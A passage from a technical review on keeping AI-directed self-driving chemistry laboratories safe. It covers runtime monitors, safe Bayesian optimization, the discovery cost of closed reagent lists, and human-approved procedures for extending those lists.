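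*Safe-SDL* lists incidents that self-driving laboratories have reported, including material mix-ups, collisions between robots and equipment, and reactions that overwhelmed the cooling. It doesn't give the frequency of each.

The contents of a vial can also differ from the laboratory's records after a reaction. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made both the intended compound and an unexpected by-product of the same mass, so the mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them. The system continued as if the step had succeeded and ended up with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add NMR spectroscopy, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass by their structure.

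To reduce these risks, the approved table can specify the supplier's product number, the purity and an expiry date as well as the name. The execution check can then compare these details with the bottle's barcode. This still depends on someone having put the right substance in the bottle.

### Equipment faults

Faulty equipment can turn an approved experiment into a different one. If a blocked needle delivers only a third of the solvent, a mixture planned at 1 mol/L ends up at nearly 3 mol/L. If the stirrer stops, reactants can collect in one part of the vessel and react suddenly when stirring resumes. The Toronto campaign's agent, which ran operational checks but not chemical ones, flagged failed sample transfers. Only measurements were lost in those failures, because the reactions had already finished.

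Reviews of molecule-designing agents, such as *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), treat safety as depending on the software, hardware, materials, people and procedures together. Safety checks have to continue after the robot starts work, because nobody can detect a later fault by reading the proposal.

*Safe-SDL* proposes a controller that corrects commands during the experiment by using a control barrier function, h. This function is positive in safe conditions and zero at the limit. The controller allows h to fall only slowly as it approaches zero:

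dh/dt ≥ −γh

For a limit of 80 °C, h can be 80 minus the current temperature. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by up to 2 degrees per minute at 60 °C, by 0.5 at 75 °C and not at all at 80 °C. When the planned feed rate would heat the mixture faster than this, the controller uses the closest rate that satisfies the condition.

This works only if the thermometer is accurate and the controller has enough influence over the temperature. If too much reactant has already accumulated, the mixture may keep heating up even with the pump off and the cooling at full power. *Safe-SDL* therefore also calls for passive protection in high-pressure work, such as relief valves and rupture disks, which open without software.

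The simulation before each experiment has a similar weakness, because it depends on a value for the heat the reaction releases. For new reactions, *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions until someone has measured that heat. The paper presents the rejected catalyst addition as a documented case but gives no measurements from it and leaves deployment results to future work. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) later takes the same approach, checking container volumes, stirring speeds and chemical compatibility in simulation before the robot acts.

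### Safe experiments that share a container

Two harmless experiments can become dangerous when their waste mixes. Suppose one approved experiment uses hydrochloric acid and another uses bleach, which contains sodium hypochlorite. The robot runs them in separate vials and then empties both into the same waste bottle, where the acid and bleach react to release chlorine gas. A rule that only checks combinations within a single experiment wouldn't catch this, because no single experiment uses both chemicals.

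The software can prevent it by keeping track of what is in each container. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, turn written safety rules into monitors that do this. For the rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, a language model fills in a form with six fields:

- the type of rule (chemical incompatibility)
- the substances (HCl and NaClO)
- the actions it applies to (pouring, transferring and mixing)
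- the condition to check (the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance)
- the severity (high)
- the response (block the action)

Ordinary software converts the form into a monitor and checks each relevant action against the current contents, volumes and temperatures. The language model isn't used while the robot is working, so it can't reinterpret a rule during an experiment.

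The researchers started from 203 rules in laboratory manuals, hazard statements, expert instructions and chemical references, and rephrased them to make 812 training examples. They then tested the monitors on 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios:

| How the rules became forms | Unsafe scenarios caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text-pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 41 | 7 |
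| Correct forms supplied by people | 54 | 4 |

The model's monitors missed 29 dangerous scenarios, 13 of them because the model misread rules. No version caught the other 16, even with perfect forms, because the software had no monitor for those hazards. One of the missing monitor types would have tracked heat-producing reactions, so the existing monitors wouldn't catch the concentration problem described above.

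Yang and colleagues also report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% of simulated episodes before the language model was fine-tuned to 23.8% with the finished system. Both systems had monitors, so the difference measures better reading of the rules, not the effect of adding monitors.

In a pouring test designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, a robot without a safety layer averaged 2.8 violations per attempt, compared with 0.6 for the full system. All these results come from simulations, in which a container's recorded contents are always correct. A real laboratory would also have to deal with mislabelled bottles and faulty sensors.

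### What reviewers miss

The people who approve a list may not know about a hazard. Stuart (2023), in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments*, notes that laboratory work is often new and that the literature chemists use to develop procedures describes the risks of that work poorly. A reviewer who relies on published procedures can approve a dangerous pair, such as sodium hydride in DMF, because so many papers use it.

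Databases of dangerous reactions can help. *Chemical Safety Library* (Durbin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an open collection of the same name from the non-profit Pistoia Alliance and the chemical information service CAS. Chemists contribute hazardous reactions through an incident form. The student team that wrote the paper searched the public database PubChem for further reactions between two or more reagents.

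Each experiment on the example list combines one solvent, one base and one catalyst. That gives only 72 pairs and 112 combinations of all three, few enough to look up individually in a hazard database. The search also has to include the starting materials and products. A combination may be missing from the database only because nobody has reported an accident with it.

Random spot checks are a poor substitute for a complete review. If two of the 480 experiments are dangerous, a random sample of 50 has only about a 20% chance of including at least one of them. It is better for reviewers to look for the worst cases, such as the strongest base at the highest concentration and temperature.

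Calorimetry can supply the missing numbers for those cases. One measurement gives the heat of the intended reaction, which goes into the formula for the adiabatic temperature rise. Another gives the temperature at which the mixture, when warmed, begins to heat itself. The laboratory can then require that the intended reaction's highest possible temperature stay well below that temperature.

Tests for self-heating should include the most concentrated mixture that the list allows. In Yang's tests of sodium hydride in DMF, self-heating began at about 76 °C in the weaker mixture but at 40 °C in the stronger one. Testing only the weaker mixture would have made 60 °C look acceptable for both. The measured starting temperature also depends on the instrument's sensitivity, so the temperature limit needs a safety margin.

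Software could carry out part of the review. Liu and colleagues suggest connecting their laboratory agent to El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent that Kang, Leong and colleagues presented in June 2026. The safety agent could assess hazards before a researcher approves a campaign's limits. An assessment at that stage could improve the vetted list itself, but Liu and colleagues haven't tested the combination.

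### Safe Bayesian optimization

A laboratory can also use measurements taken during the campaign to learn which conditions are safe. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), safe Bayesian optimization requires every trial to stay within the limits. One of the paper's examples is a reactor whose temperature must never exceed a critical value. In ordinary constrained optimization, by contrast, some unsafe trials may be acceptable as long as the final answer is safe.

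The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. A chemical campaign could use it like this:

1. The chemist chooses a measurable safety quantity and supplies at least one experiment that is known to be safe. The quantity could be q(x) = 80 − peak temperature, which has to stay at or above zero.
2. A Gaussian process predicts q for every candidate x, with an average μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x).
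3. The software allows a candidate only if a pessimistic prediction is still safe, meaning that μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0. A larger β makes the method more cautious.
4. The optimizer chooses an allowed candidate that may give a better yield or reveal more of the safe region.

Suppose a reaction has run safely at 0.2 mol/L, and β is 2. At 0.4 mol/L the process predicts a margin of 25 degrees with an uncertainty of 5, so the pessimistic margin is 15 degrees and the software allows the experiment. At 0.8 mol/L it predicts a margin of 10 degrees with an uncertainty of 8, so the pessimistic margin is −6 degrees and the software blocks the experiment. If the result at 0.4 mol/L reduces the uncertainty at 0.8 mol/L to 4 degrees without changing the prediction there, the pessimistic margin rises to 2 degrees and the blocked experiment becomes available.

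The guarantee is quite different from that of a grammar:

| | Grammar | Safe Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | Every finished proposal is on the list | The safety quantity stays within its limit with high probability |
| What it relies on | Correct software | Correct software and assumptions about the chemistry |
| Hazards it can exclude | Any that reviewers recognize and remove | Only those that the safety quantity measures |

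A method that monitors temperature gives no protection against a toxic gas. If the laboratory sets several limits, the guarantee that all of them hold is weaker than the guarantee for each one alone. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the combined probability as (1 − δ)^q for q limits that each hold with probability 1 − δ. Three limits that each hold with 99% probability therefore have a combined probability of about 97%.

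### When the assumptions fail

SafeOpt needs a starting point that really is safe, measurements whose noise follows the assumed pattern, and a safety quantity that varies as smoothly as the Gaussian process implies. It also needs a number B that limits how sharply that quantity can vary. Formally, B is an upper bound on the safety function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions the chosen model can represent.

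The bound B determines how cautious the method has to be. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) restates the theorem. If the measurements are noise-free and B is correct, setting β = B rules out unsafe trials. If the measurements are noisy, a suitably chosen β keeps the trials safe with high probability.

Suppose the predicted margin is 10 degrees with an uncertainty of 5, and the correct bound is 3. The pessimistic margin is 10 − 3 × 5 = −5 degrees, so the experiment should not run. If a user sets the bound to 1, the margin becomes 5 degrees and the software allows the experiment. If a user sets it to 10 to be careful, the margin becomes −40 degrees and the method may never get beyond its starting point, which *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes as "getting stuck".

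Nobody has a simple way to find the right value for an unknown reaction, and a value estimated from the data may be too low. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes earlier findings that a function fitted to data tends to have a smaller norm than the true function.

Thermal runaways make this especially worrying. While the cooling keeps up, the peak temperature may change only slightly with concentration. Beyond a certain point, a small increase in concentration can push the peak most of the way to the full adiabatic rise. Measurements from the mild region would look smooth and give little warning of the jump.

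*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice while they depend on such a bound. To address this, *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the bound from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* proves a safety guarantee for a method of this kind. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) instead has the user specify a limit on how much the safety quantity can change over a given distance. Engineers can interpret this limit more easily, but it also has to be correct, and it would have to be very high to allow for a sudden runaway.

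In practice, these methods have reduced violations but not eliminated them. *Safe Learning-Based Optimization of Model Predictive Control* (2024) used safe optimization to charge a battery quickly. Safe optimization broke a limit in 6 of 40 trials, compared with 16 of 40 for ordinary optimization. None of the 6 violations involved the temperature limit. The researchers had set β to 1, which allowed violations in up to 32% of trials, so the observed rate of 15% was within the permitted range. A chemist would choose a much larger β for a reaction that might explode.

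*A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) reports that chemical engineers have used related methods to tune isotope separation, with about 80% fewer violations. That reduction is useful when a violation spoils a batch, but it isn't enough when a single violation could injure someone.

### Using both guarantees

A laboratory can combine the vetted list, V, with the safety model by removing every experiment that hasn't yet passed the model's pessimistic test. If Ŝ is the set of experiments that pass, the software rebuilds the grammar from V ∩ Ŝ, instead of from V, before each proposal. A safety model that is too optimistic still can't add anything that people haven't approved, and one that is too cautious only removes options.

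This is most useful for quantities such as concentration, temperature and feed rate, where neighbouring values usually behave alike. It is less useful for named reagents, because a safe result in toluene is weak evidence of safety in DMSO, and a Gaussian process that treats solvents as bare labels has no information about their chemical similarity. For each new combination of reagents, the laboratory should therefore look up the known hazards and measure the heat released, then start with a small, dilute experiment that would stay within its limits even if the cooling failed.

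## What a closed list costs in discovery and how it can be extended

A mask, an execution check and a safety model can exclude experiments from a campaign but cannot add new ones. Some of the excluded experiments may be safe and work better than anything on the list.

### Defining the cost

The cost of a closed list is the best result available anywhere minus the best result on the list. Only safe experiments count, since nobody loses anything by missing a high yield from a mixture that explodes. If S is the safe set, V is a vetted list that lies inside it, and f(x) is the yield of experiment x, then

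cost = max f(x) over S − max f(x) over V

In the earlier example, the six harmless experiments gave at most 40%, while caesium carbonate in acetonitrile would have given 90%, so the list lowered the best result by 50 percentage points.

A campaign confined to V can't measure this cost, because the first term depends on experiments outside V. The campaign would produce the same data even if no safe experiment anywhere gave more than 40%, in which case the cost would be zero.

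The data do limit how much yield could be lost by keeping to the list, because a yield can't exceed 100%. If the best result so far is 95%, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. If it is 40%, the loss could be anywhere from 0 to 60 points. A low best yield is therefore a reason to look beyond the list, though it doesn't prove that anything better exists. The data set no such limit for quantities without a known maximum, such as a hydrogen production rate.

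A campaign may also miss the best experiment on its own list. Suppose the best possible experiment would yield 90%, the best listed one yields 70%, and the best one the campaign finds yields 60%. The list accounts for 20 of the 30 missing percentage points, and the search accounts for the other 10. A longer list could narrow the first gap but widen the second, because the same number of experiments would have to cover more options.

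### A replay test with hidden ligands

A laboratory can measure the cost in miniature on a reaction for which chemists have already tested every combination of a set of options. One suitable dataset covers a direct arylation, which attaches an aromatic ring to an imidazole. It has 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the catalyst's metal and tune its behaviour), 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures, for 1,728 measured reactions. The test could go like this:

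1. Hide four of the ligands. Each one takes 144 reactions with it, which leaves a list of 1,152.
2. Look up the best yield in the full table and in the shortened list. The difference is the cost of hiding those ligands.
3. Run each proposer many times on both lists with the same budget, and compare the best yields it finds.
4. Repeat with other sets of hidden ligands.

Looking up the yields doesn't require a proposer, and the average cost over all possible choices of hidden ligands follows from a short formula. Let b₁ be the best yield with the best ligand, b₂ the best yield with the second-best ligand, and so on. Then

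average cost = Σₖ (bₖ − bₖ₊₁) × P(the top k ligands are all hidden)

If four of twelve ligands are hidden at random, the best one is missing in 33% of cases, both of the top two in 9%, and all of the top three in 2%. If the four best yields were 100%, 90%, 84% and 80%, hiding four ligands would lower the best available yield by about 4 percentage points on average. The loss would be zero in two thirds of cases and at least 10 points in the rest.

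The proposers' results may be quite different. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, ran five language models on this dataset and six others. With or without reasoning and tools, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided CgMe-PPh, the best ligand for the arylation, so hiding it would probably make little difference to their results.

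It could make a large difference to another proposer. *Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis* (2025) describes Chemma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained further on chemical reactions. For the same arylation, Chemma first suggested the ligand XPhos, which gave 77%, and then CgMe-PPh, which gave 91%. With a different base and solvent, CgMe-PPh reached 100%.

Hiding ligands can even improve the result. If 5% of the 1,728 reactions are good and none of the good ones uses the four hidden ligands, the share of good reactions among those that remain rises to 7.5%. The chance that 20 random experiments include at least one good reaction then rises from 64% to 79%.

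It also matters how the laboratory chooses which ligands to hide. Hiding ligands at random shows what is lost when a list omits options arbitrarily. The laboratory could instead hide the newest ligands to imitate an outdated list, or the ligands that appear least often in publications to imitate a cautious one.

The models' training data may have included text about the dataset, so a control run should replace the ligands' names with neutral labels and keep their chemical properties. Akke and colleagues did this and often got similar performance, which they take as a sign that the models used the properties instead of recalling the answer.

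The test still gives only a lower limit, because chemists chose the twelve ligands and nobody has measured any others for this table. A thirteenth ligand might work at room temperature or with a cheaper metal.

### General coupling conditions from a short list

A short list can still lead to a useful discovery. In *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling*, Angello, Rathore and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions that would work for many products without adjustment. Drug chemists routinely use this reaction, which joins two ring-shaped fragments.

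The researchers narrowed the problem before the robot searched it. They used clustering to select 54 representatives from about 5,400 purchasable halides. Combining these with 54 boronates gave 2,688 possible products, from which they chose 11 that differed as much as possible. For the conditions, they kept one member of each class of similar chemicals, such as one ether solvent.

After a first round of experiments, they dropped three of the seven catalysts, one because it performed poorly and two because their yields followed the same pattern as another catalyst's. That left 3 solvents, 2 bases, 2 temperatures and 4 catalysts, or 48 sets of conditions, and 528 reactions in all.

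A machine-learning model then chose reactions in five rounds. It favoured conditions that were likely to improve the average yield and products whose yields it was least sure about. The researchers tested its best conditions on 20 products that it had not seen:

| | Established conditions | Best conditions found |
|---|---|---|
| Average yield | 21% | 46% |
| Products with more than 10% yield | 11 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

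The established conditions dated from 2009, and more than 590 papers and patent applications had cited them. The better conditions found later used a common solvent, sodium carbonate, a commercial palladium catalyst and a temperature of 100 °C. The discovery was the combination, so a list of familiar ingredients was enough to find it.

How much the closed list lowered the yield is unknown. The average yield was 46%, so other conditions could raise it by at most 54 percentage points. Angello and colleagues plan to add newer ligands and reagents to the list to find better conditions.

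### Reagents left out by habit

Chemists usually fill a list with reagents they know. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues examined whether this preference is justified. They studied metal oxides that crystallize around amines, a large family of nitrogen compounds. A database of 5,010 such structures contained 415 amines, but the 70 most common appeared in 79% of the structures.

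The popular amines might have been cheaper, easier to buy or more likely to form crystals. To find out, the researchers bought 27 popular amines and 28 that were rare in the database or absent from it. The two groups did not differ significantly in price. The researchers ran 548 experiments, about ten with each amine, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random within sensible limits. At least one experiment gave a crystal good enough to publish for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%). The popular amines showed no advantage, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

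A laboratory that had approved only the 27 popular amines would have missed 21 of the 38 that worked. Any list of 27 would have missed at least 11, and 27 amines drawn at random from the 55 would include about 19 of the successful ones on average. The popular list contained 17, so the chemists' preferences were no better than random selection.

Chemists also chose reaction conditions by habit. In student notebooks from three years of related work, almost all reactions were run at pH 8, the value in the first published report, although the random experiments succeeded over a wide pH range. Models trained on the notebooks reproduced this narrow range. In a test with 11 new amines, 7 of which could form good crystals, the model trained on human choices missed 2 of the 7, while the model trained on random experiments identified all 7 from about 20% fewer reactions.

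These experiments measured whether crystals formed, so they don't show how many percentage points of yield are lost by using a list written from habit. To write a better list, Jia and colleagues recommend listing all the options, excluding those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and sampling at random from the rest. For a vetted list, this means that every exclusion needs a reason. If too many options remain to review, a random sample is less biased than the chemist's favourites.

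*Data-science driven autonomous process optimization* chose ligands by clustering them according to computed properties, an alternative to random sampling. It concluded that a broad and unbiased set of options was the most critical part of a successful optimization.

### Generators limited to purchasable building blocks

Software that designs new molecules provides measurements on a much larger scale. Such programs often propose molecules that nobody can make. Gao, Luo and Coley (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Navigating Synthesizable Chemical Space*, addressed this with SynFormer, which writes a recipe for making a molecule instead of writing only the molecule itself. Each recipe has up to five steps and uses 115 possible types of reaction to combine building blocks from a supplier's catalogue, which lists 223,244 of them.

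SynFormer predicts a numerical description of the building block to use, and ordinary software substitutes the nearest block in stock, so the model doesn't need a mask over the catalogue. The resulting space contains more than 10⁶⁰ molecules, so a closed list of ingredients can still allow an enormous number of products.

The researchers then gave SynFormer existing molecules and counted how many it could rebuild. It rebuilt 66% of a sample from the catalogue supplier's collection of makeable molecules, but only 20% of a sample from ChEMBL, a database of biologically active compounds. The list doesn't explain all the failures, because SynFormer missed about a third of the supplier's sample even though most of the supplier's molecules should be possible to make from the listed blocks and reactions.

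Sun, Bagni and colleagues (2025), in *SynLlama*, came closer to isolating the effect of the list. They trained a small Llama model to write recipes from a similar catalogue. Because the model writes building blocks as text, it sometimes names one outside the catalogue. The researchers first counted only recipes with listed blocks, then added recipes whose unlisted blocks were on sale from other suppliers. The table shows how many of 1,000 molecules the model rebuilt:

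| Source of the molecules | Listed blocks only | With other purchasable blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's collection | 691 | 741 |
| ChEMBL | 197 | 287 |

Restricted to the catalogue, the model therefore missed at least 50 molecules in the first set and 90 in the second, where the additional blocks raised the total by 46%. The true losses are probably higher, because the model had no training on the outside blocks and used the same reactions in both counts. The losses were larger for molecules that chemists had made for their biological effects than for those designed around the catalogue.

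Rebuilding a molecule measures discovery only indirectly. In *Rethinking Molecule Synthesizability with Chain-of-Reaction*, Lee, Kreis and colleagues (2025) compared two searches for high-scoring molecules on 13 drug-design tasks: one that could produce any molecule, and one that used their system, ReaSyn, to replace each candidate with a similar molecule that can be made from the listed blocks and reactions. The average scores were almost equal, at 0.633 without the restriction and 0.638 with it. The restricted search scored higher on 10 of the tasks.

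The best molecule in a larger space is always at least as good as the best in the smaller one, so the restricted search must have looked in better places. It also used a model that predicted the scores. Without that model, its average fell to 0.619, slightly below the unrestricted search's.

The loss was much larger than average on a task based on the diabetes drug sitagliptin, where the restricted search scored 0.342 and the unrestricted one 0.524. Gao and colleagues had found much smaller losses on this task with SynFormer. They noted that molecules that can't be made often score well on it. Part of the 0.182 gap may therefore come from such molecules, and excluding them from a list is not a real loss.

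### A better ligand from outside the starting set

Chemma's developers also used the model without a fixed list on a real reaction, a previously unreported Suzuki coupling to make a type of nitrogen-containing ring compound. Chemma suggested two ligands for the first round and the chemists chose seven. All nine gave yields below 15%.

The developers trained Chemma further on these results and asked for three more ligands. One of them, the known compound PAd₃, gave 67%. Other solvents brought no improvement, and the whole search took 15 experiments. If the vetted list had contained only the nine ligands and the original solvent, the best result would have been more than 52 points lower.

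The chemists had also changed the solvent before the second round, from p-xylene to 1,4-dioxane. Some of the improvement may come from that change, and retesting the first nine ligands in dioxane would show how much. Kumar and colleagues point out that a result like this can be credited only to the whole system unless someone tests its parts separately. Here the system included a language model, chemists, and a round of failed experiments.

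Chemma did worse when it invented ligands. The chemists synthesized three of them. Two gave yields of 6% and 16%, and the third hardly worked. The best reagents for a laboratory to add to its list first are known ones that it can buy, because they cost less to try and their hazards are more likely to be on record.

### An option to decline

The entry "no suitable experiment" lets a model decline when it expects every listed option to fail. It is more useful if the grammar also requires a reason from a short enum:

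- the remaining experiments are unlikely to improve the result
- a useful reagent is missing
- the remaining experiments raise a safety concern

While a chemist looks into the reason, the software can run an experiment that an optimizer picks from the same list, so the robot isn't idle overnight. If the reason is a safety concern, the robot should wait.

The option to decline works badly if the model chooses between it and the experiments token by token. If the model would otherwise propose caesium carbonate, which isn't on the list, it will put most of its probability on "caesium". When the mask blocks that token, the first token of "no suitable experiment" may still be much less likely than the first token of a listed experiment. It is more reliable to ask the model in a separate request whether to decline, before it chooses an experiment.

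A model's decision to decline may be wrong. Möller and colleagues' agent stopped short of its target and recommended a new formulation, but nobody knows whether a few more experiments would have been enough. The replay test can measure how reliable such decisions are. The laboratory hides every ligand that gives a good yield and counts how often the model declines, then restores them and counts again. A useful model declines often when the good ligands are hidden and rarely when they are available.

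### From a request to a new version of the list

When a model declines because something is missing, it should be able to say what it wants. It can do this in free text without weakening the boundary, as long as the text goes to people and no instrument can execute it. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Request.** The model names the substance, the conditions, the reason, and the yield it expects. The software stores this in a database that the robot's software can't read.
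2. **Hazard review.** A chemist checks the substance against everything it could meet, including the waste, and decides which combinations to consider.
3. **Small-scale trial.** A person runs or supervises a small, dilute experiment under a single-use approval.
4. **Decision.** The chemist approves specific rows, refuses them or asks for more data.
5. **New version.** The software adds the approved rows to the table, builds a new grammar from it, and tests that the grammar allows exactly those rows.

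If Vₖ is the current version of the list and Aₖ is the set of approved additions, the next version is Vₖ₊₁ = Vₖ ∪ Aₖ. The model can propose only experiments from the current version, so the guarantee still holds after each extension. The model's output cannot change the list unless a person approves the change. Every proposal and result should include the list's version number, so that people can later tell which options were available.

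The small-scale trial is mainly meant to reveal heat, gas or other unexpected behaviour, so its yield shouldn't decide whether a reagent is added to the list. Chemma's first nine ligands all did poorly in one solvent, and a single trial can't show whether the ligand or the solvent caused the poor result. Rejecting every reagent that does poorly once would also favour familiar ones, whose best conditions chemists already know.

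The request should include a predicted yield so that the laboratory can compare it with the measured yield. After twenty or thirty requests, the chemists will know whether the model's suggestions are worth their time. *Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis* warns that Chemma may suggest incompatible conditions or routes that don't work, and strongly recommends that experienced chemists review the model's protocols before any laboratory work.

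A long record of past experiments may make requests for new reagents less imaginative. Akke and colleagues found that language models keep close to the experiments already in the prompt, changing only a few fields at a time. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning texts, but they mostly chose options whose results were fairly predictable. Explicitly telling them to explore made no difference. They explored more when the researchers removed the record and let them use the data only through a statistical tool, though this didn't clearly improve the results. A laboratory could try asking for new reagents in a separate prompt that summarizes the results without listing every experiment. Akke and colleagues studied choices within a fixed list, so this may not help with requests.

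### Optimizers with expanding search spaces

Optimizers can also work with a space that grows. *A multi objective active learning platform and web app for reaction optimization* describes Bayesian optimization software that lets chemists modify the conditions during a campaign. The chemist decides what to add, much as in the request procedure, but the software does not suggest additions.

For continuous variables, an optimizer can suggest the extension itself. If the best yields all occur at 60 °C, the upper limit of the range, a surrogate model can predict the yield at 70 °C. But if the optimizer could widen its own range, it could move to 70 °C and perhaps on to 80 and 90 °C, and it would lose the fixed boundary that makes optimizers easy to vet. The software can instead treat "try 70 °C" as a request and keep the range fixed until a chemist approves the change.

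Extending a list of named reagents is harder. An optimizer that treats ligands as bare labels can't suggest a new one, because it has no information about anything outside its list. If it uses their chemical properties instead, it can score a supplier's whole catalogue and propose the most promising ligands for review. A language model can also suggest a reagent that isn't in any catalogue the laboratory has loaded.

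Once a reagent is on the list, the optimizer has an advantage over the language model in trying it. Its acquisition function scores options higher when their outcomes are uncertain, so the optimizer may test a new ligand before a familiar one with a higher predicted yield. A language model that proposes experiments similar to its earlier ones may not select the new ligand.

Molecule generators have a similar problem with new entries. Lee and colleagues added 37,386 building blocks to the catalogue after training. ReaSyn rebuilt 77% of the test molecules from the supplier's own collection, but 41% of those made with the new blocks. For SynFormer, the figures were 64% and 15%. Adding an entry to a list lets the model choose it but doesn't ensure that it will. After each extension, the laboratory should therefore reserve a few experiments for the new entries or let an optimizer choose them.

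### How reviewer time limits growth

Suppose a chemist can spend four hours a week on reviews and each request takes 40 minutes. That allows six reviews a week. If the model makes one request per batch and the robot runs two batches a day, 14 requests arrive each week and the backlog grows by eight. After ten weeks, 80 requests are waiting, and clearing them would take more than 13 weeks even if no new ones arrived.

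Each request to add a reagent also takes more work as the list grows, because reviewers must check the new reagent against more existing ones. The example list has 6 solvents, 5 bases and 4 catalysts, which form 74 pairs. Doubling the number of each would bring the total to 296, leaving reviewers 222 new pairs to check. At five minutes per pair, that takes 18.5 hours, or nearly five weeks at about four hours of review a week. Doubling the list again would add 888 pairs and take more than 18 weeks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of reagents, so if weekly review time is fixed, the number of reagents grows only with the square root of time.

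Narrow approvals save a lot of work. Allowing caesium carbonate everywhere in the example list would add 104 experiments and 10 new pairs, while allowing it only in toluene with catalyst B would add 5 experiments and 2 new pairs. If the results are good, the chemist can review further combinations.

Reviews may also come too late for the campaign that prompted them, as when a request waits a week but the campaign ends in three days. The laboratory can avoid some of these delays by describing the goal to an unmasked model before the campaign and asking it for suggestions. Chemists then review the suggestions that are not on the list, and the robot starts with the extended list.

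A campaign's best result so far can help reviewers prioritize requests, since a campaign stuck at 40% has more to gain than one that has reached 95%.

### Pressure to approve too quickly

Reviewers feel pressure to hurry when requests pile up or the robot sits idle. This is made worse by the fact that most requests will probably be harmless. If 2% are dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 98% of the time and may go for months without seeing a reason to slow down.

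When reviewers spend less time on each request, dangerous approvals can increase faster than the number of reviews. Suppose a careful reviewer handles 300 requests a year, 6 of them dangerous, and misses 5% of the dangerous ones. The list then gains 0.3 dangerous entries per year, or about one every three years. Spending half as long on each request allows 600 reviews. If the reviewer then misses 20% of the 12 dangerous requests, the list gains 2.4 dangerous entries per year, eight times as many. These entries stay on the list, where every later campaign can choose them.

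A procedure that is too slow or rigid also causes problems, such as the unreviewed change to the injection limit in the Toronto campaign. A quick route for small, low-risk changes, such as adding a temperature between two approved ones, makes people less tempted to skip review.

Some rules reduce the pressure. A request that nobody has reviewed should stay refused, however long it has waited. The person who judges the hazard shouldn't be the one who needs the result. That person can also assess the substance before reading the model's argument for it, since a convincing account of the expected yield is irrelevant to whether the mixture is safe.

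The laboratory can test the reviewers too, by occasionally submitting a request it knows is dangerous, such as sodium hydride in another solvent that reacts with it. The software must mark these test requests so that they are never added to the list, even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers approve 3 of 20 test requests, the laboratory should give them more time per request or accept fewer requests from the model.
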